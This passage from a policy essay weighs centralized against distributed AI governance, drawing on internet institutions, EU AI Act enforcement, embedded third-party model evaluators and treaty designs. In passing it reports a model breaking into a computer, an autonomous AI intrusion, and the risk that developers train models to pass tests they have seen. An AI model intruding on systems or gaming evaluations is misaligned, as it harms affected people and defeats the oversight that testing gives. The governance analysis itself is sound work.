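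Their advice on technical standards is sounder. They want the UN to draw attention to the many standards bodies already working on AI, but not try to run them. An engineer with a better design for a message format should not need member states to vote on it.

They also admit that the summit produced too little action, and they want the AI dialogue to collect ambitious commitments from governments, companies and others and track them publicly. This would need no legal power. For example, the dialogue could publish an annual list of developers that had let outsiders test their models before release. But people came to the IGF partly because they risked nothing by doing so. A company that expects to see its failures on a public list may not attend, and no one at the UN can make it. Unlike a discussion, though, a list can include companies that promised nothing.

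## Which AI risks could distributed governance handle, and which need a central authority?

Governments and companies can keep adding AI governance organizations without causing technical failures, so they have no technical reason to put one in charge of the others. Whether they need a central authority for other reasons depends on the task. A company mainly hurts itself if it ignores a shared message format, but it could hurt people everywhere by ignoring a ban on dangerous training.

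### Six trade-offs and the internet's record

Cihon and colleagues studied how governments organized trade, environmental policy and other fields, and identified six considerations for deciding whether to centralize AI governance. Internet governance offers some evidence on each.

| Consideration | Effect on the case for a central body | Internet record |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Favors it | Partly confirms: ICANN has power, but because it controls the root zone |
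| Cost of taking part | Favors it | Mixed: many forums are expensive to follow, but so is ICANN |
| Slowness and brittleness | Counts against it | Confirms brittleness; both kinds of body were slow |
| Breadth against depth | Counts against it | Confirms, except where companies need a contract |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Mixed: it worked for some governments and failed for Huawei |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Good among technical bodies; no test for dangerous technology |

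A central body can influence policy well beyond its own subject. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures because they feared conflicting with the World Trade Organization's rules. Without such a body, policies can work against each other for a long time. Under the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged companies to switch to chemicals called HFCs, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to correct this.

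Internet engineers foresaw the shortage of IPv4 addresses in 1990, but they had no power to order networks to switch to a new protocol. A central authority could have given that order. But a central authority can also act on a bad forecast, as the US government did that same year when it began requiring its agencies to buy OSI products.

Centralization should also make taking part cheaper, because a small country or nonprofit would have fewer meetings to attend and fewer experts to hire. Participants in the UN's AI dialogue already complain that there are too many forums. But ICANN is the only place to apply for a top-level domain, and applicants from Africa and Latin America still filed less than 2% of the applications in 2026.

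The evidence on speed doesn't clearly favor either approach, because intergovernmental bodies tend to be slow to agree on a rule and distributed ones are slow to get everyone to follow it. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. The later round also covered services and patents, so the number of countries was not the only cause of the delay. Governments took 24 years to revise the ITU's telecommunications treaty. IPv6, which spread without a treaty, took about 30 years to reach half of Google's users.

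The internet gives better evidence on brittleness. One company's lawsuits helped paralyze AFRINIC, the African address registry, but the other four registries kept operating normally. If a single registry had served the whole world, the same lawsuits could have threatened address policy everywhere. But dividing authority does not protect against a shared flaw. Tens of thousands of independent networks all use a routing protocol with no built-in check on false announcements.

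It is hard to get many countries to join a treaty with strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cybersecurity agreements involve the same trade-off, since the Budapest Convention binds only the countries that join it, while the norms for all UN members are voluntary. ICANN largely avoids this problem because a registry that rejects its terms gets no domain.

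Forum shopping usually works best for powerful states. The United States kept domain names away from the ITU, and Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty after refusing to join the European one. Forum shopping can also be useful, as when campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and got a ban elsewhere.

Separate bodies can also learn to coordinate. The IETF, ICANN and the address registries coordinate well because each needs the others' records to be correct. But none of them has had to stop every network from doing something dangerous, so their success is no evidence that a similar group could do so.

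### Four tasks

| Task | Who must comply | What one refusal costs | Who can enforce | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for AI agents | Companies whose agents deal with one another | Mostly lost business for the company that refuses | Customers and partners | Passwords and keys |
| Reports of incidents and flaws | Developers, testers, software maintainers | Others repeat the mistake or fix it late | Governments, through a legal duty to report | Flaws without a fix; victims' identities |
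| Tests for dangerous abilities | Frontier developers and those close behind | An untested model, and an excuse for rivals | Governments with power over the developer or its market | Test questions, model weights, hazardous results |
| Binding limits on the most dangerous training or use | Everyone capable of it | Possibly a catastrophe | Governments, through control of chips, data centers and criminal law | Weights and dangerous methods |

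From top to bottom, more of the harm from a company's refusal falls on others rather than on the company itself. The need for secrecy also grows, which makes the IETF's practice of debating on public mailing lists harder to copy.

### Protocols for AI agents

Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one company's AI agent hand work to another's. Each agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), developers previously had to write custom code for every pairing of agents built on different frameworks. With 20 frameworks there are 190 pairs, but a shared protocol needs only 20 implementations, one for each framework. More than 150 organizations back A2A, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

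In August 2026, A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect agents to tools and databases. Competing companies agreed on basic protocols and a neutral organization to look after them, without any government ordering it.

The IETF started later. Its blog post *Agentic AI communications* (2026) identifies communication between agents, and between agents and tools, as most in need of standards. In one of its examples, an agent books a restaurant through another company's agent. The second agent needs the customer's credentials, and someone has to decide how much else it may learn about the customer. In March 2026 the IETF held a session just to take stock of efforts on agent communication, including those at other organizations, according to the Internet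 Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

In July, engineers from Huawei, Cisco, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile proposed an IETF working group on agent communication. Draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record that participants supported forming a group by 154 to 51 in a nonbinding show of hands, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the result, which is a poor sign because the IETF puts great weight on working code. One participant asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already worked at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. The chairs had said at the start that the group could coordinate with those projects but not direct them.

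The IETF did approve a narrower proposal in October, for a group to work on how a client finds an agent and learns how to reach it, possibly using the domain name system. The group's charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them.

The bodies writing AI standards seem to be dividing the work reasonably well, if untidily. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, which writes web standards. If two groups do produce competing formats, developers can write a translator or wait to see which one customers choose. A central authority would add little and might pick the wrong format.

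But a protocol can carry an instruction without making anyone obey it. Another IETF group is working on a way for publishers to state whether AI companies may train on their pages. Flanagan points out that the group is not trying to enforce those preferences or determine whether anyone has respected them. The July proposal also excluded the security of agents' behavior from its scope, and one participant objected. Another asked how to identify the person responsible for an agent's actions after its session had ended and its credentials had expired. Engineers can design a record that identifies that person, but only courts and legislatures can make them pay for the damage.

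### Reports of incidents and flaws

Incident reporting is a good task for several organizations, because warnings are useful even if some companies never send any. The Conficker group and the companies that reported the PHP flaws worked this way.

Voluntary reporting is less reliable when an incident is embarrassing. A developer that reports that its model broke into someone's computer faces bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors get most of the benefit of the lesson. Anthropic disclosed its incidents anyway, but a company with less confidence in its reputation might not. A legal duty to report would help. The European Commission can already fine the provider of a general-purpose model just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web.

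Confidential reports should go to as few people as possible. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking an unfixed flaw, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is about 90% if 10 people know it, but only about 37% if 100 do. The PHP flaws leaked even though a fairly small group knew about them.

National incident-reporting centers that use a common format and pass on urgent warnings would probably work better than one world center. A world center's complete list of unfixed flaws would be very attractive to spies and criminals, and many governments would hesitate to send reports to a center in a rival's territory. National centers could give everyone the general lesson of an incident at once and send the technical details only to those who have to fix something.

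### Testing frontier models

The EU has given one office the job of supervising the largest models. On August 2, 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to correct problems or reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the provider has its headquarters.

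Other parts of the act are more distributed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes enforcement split among several bodies, with the AI Office handling general-purpose models directly. This division is sensible because national authorities can judge how a hospital or an employer uses AI, but having all 27 member states evaluate the same frontier model separately would waste the time of the few people who know how to do it.

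The office may not have enough of those people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. The Commission also began cautiously. An official told Tech Policy Press that it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had said nothing about the first recorded intrusion by an autonomous AI system.

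The Commission has since become more active. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, the EU's powers are weakest before release, when a developer is still finding out what its model can do.

Meanwhile, the companies have voluntarily given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently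 within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. Developers also choose which assessors to admit, so an assessor may worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. Even so, these assessors can see things that the Commission could request only if it already knew about them. A regulator could use their work and add the power to compel developers, including those that admit no assessors.

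Several testers may be better or worse than one, depending on how a regulator combines their results. Suppose, for illustration, that three testers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model and err independently.

| Rule | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| One tester decides | 10% |
| The developer needs approval from any one of the three | 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% |
| The developer needs approval from all three | 0.1³ = 0.1% |

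Competition among testers lets more unsafe models through if a developer can choose the most lenient tester, but far fewer if every tester must approve the model. In practice the gain from requiring every approval would be smaller, because testers read the same research and tend to miss the same problems. This requirement would also block more safe models by mistake. METR's work with both companies makes their results easier to compare, but a weakness in its methods could affect both.

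The rule for combining results has to be set by someone with authority over the developer, which could be a national government or the EU rather than a world body. But if governments accept different tests, developers have a reason to release first wherever the test is easiest, and once a model's weights are public, people in every other country can use it.

### Binding limits

The argument for a central authority is strongest for rules where a single violation could cause a catastrophe. Examples are a ban on training a system above an agreed level of danger without certain safeguards, and a ban on helping anyone build a biological weapon. With 20 capable developers, even a high rate of voluntary compliance leaves a serious chance that one will break the rule. The Conficker group faced a milder version of this problem, because missing a single domain name could undo a day's work.

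The rule and the means of checking it have to be central. If some countries ban a kind of training and others allow it, a developer can move to a country that allows it or rent a data center there. National governments can still enforce the rule, because they have police and courts, and some control the supply of chips. No international body is likely to acquire these powers.

Governments' own AI projects are the hardest to govern. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exemptions across the countries it covered. It left defense rules out of its count because governments often do not publish them, so neither researchers nor other governments can tell a secret rule from a missing one. A limit on dangerous systems would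 miss some of their best-funded customers if it exempted military laboratories, but covering those laboratories would require states to admit inspectors to places they barely acknowledge.

A ban on dangerous uses is easier to agree on than a ban on training, because nearly every government wants to stop terrorists from making a pathogen. Governments can enforce such a ban through criminal law and rules for developers that offer models to the public, much as they handle cybercrime. But enforcement would come too late if someone used a downloaded model, so the same limits would have to apply to publishing model weights.

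### Which institution for which task?

A standards body on the IETF pattern suits the first task and can help with the others by publishing formats for incident reports and methods for testing. But it would depend on a regulator for its effect, because developers can ignore a standard that costs them money and mainly protects others. Governments often turn voluntary standards into conditions for doing business. The EU does something similar with its voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The body would also need a closed group for hazardous test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass any test it had seen.

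A body modeled on ICANN would write safety terms into contracts. The owners of large data centers could agree to rent computing power only to developers that accept outside testing, and the developers could pass conditions on to their customers. The main objection is that several of these owners would be policing themselves. A common contract could still cover most of the world's AI computing power, but the plan becomes plausible only if governments require the contract terms, and then most of the governing would fall to the public regulator. ICANN's arbitration record is also discouraging, because a finding that a data center's owner had broken its promises would not recall a model that the data center had already helped to train.

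*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design that keeps national regulators in charge. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for oversight. Each state would adopt the standards in its own law and supervise its own developers. The organization would certify states, not companies or AI projects. States could enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the plan to the UN bodies for aviation and shipping. The aviation body, for example, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not license the airlines.

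This would spread the work and let countries keep different legal systems. It would also give companies an interest in one another's behavior, since every exporter in a country could lose its market if the country's regulator were lax.

However, the United States might refuse to join. Other countries would then have to ban goods made with the AI that many of their own companies rely on, and customs officers would struggle to tell which goods those were. Supporters could reply that American developers would lobby their government to join if they stood to lose foreign customers. Three of these developers have already signed an international call that their government did not. The threat of losing customers might work if Europe, Japan and India acted together, but their threat to ban American AI is not very credible while they have few substitutes. The proposal also covers only civilian AI,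 so it would not settle what military laboratories may do.

AI governance is now roughly a regime complex, made up of the UN's panel and dialogue, China's new organization, the EU, the standards bodies and the companies' own agreements. Its main weakness is that each body can assume another is dealing with the worst risks. To catch this, Cihon and colleagues suggested regularly checking whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could do the checking, and governments could centralize more if the results were bad.

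This is a reasonable defense for agent protocols and incident reports, where governments can safely watch and adjust. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because the first clear sign of a gap might be the catastrophe itself. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) adds that governments tend to respond to unexpected events through existing institutions because creating new ones takes longer. If the only institutions available are forums and coordinators, governments may have nothing suitable to use. Stix also warns that a coordinator tends to amplify what its members already agree on, and that the best-funded efforts can dominate the common position.

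The fifth design is a treaty body that deals only with catastrophic misuse. It would keep a short list of prohibited training and uses, inspect the facilities that could carry them out, and report violations to governments, which would enforce the rules. The mandate is deliberately narrow because a body that also handled copyright, jobs and chatbots would give every government more reasons to refuse to join.

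The best objection to a central body, as Cihon and colleagues explain, is that an institution holding all the authority would fail everywhere at once if industry captured it or it used a bad test. A weak body might also survive for decades and block a better one, and Stix notes that institutions are difficult to change once governments have set them up. The internet's record supports this worry. Governments cannot agree whether to revise the ITU's treaty, and they have kept both versions.

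Several precautions would reduce the danger. The treaty could set a minimum and let national regulators be stricter, so that a lenient central decision would not force them to be lenient too. Two inspection teams with different methods could examine the same developer, and a model would need to satisfy both. Governments could also review the list of prohibited activities every few years, keeping the old list in force until they agreed on a new one. This would be safer than letting the list expire unless renewed, because a deadlock would then leave no list at all.

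An inspectorate with copies of every developer's most dangerous results would be a prime target for spies, and a leak would undo the benefits of having one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working inside the companies, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, and taking away only their conclusions. Governments would then have to trust conclusions they could not fully check, and the United States and China would each want some of their own people on the team.
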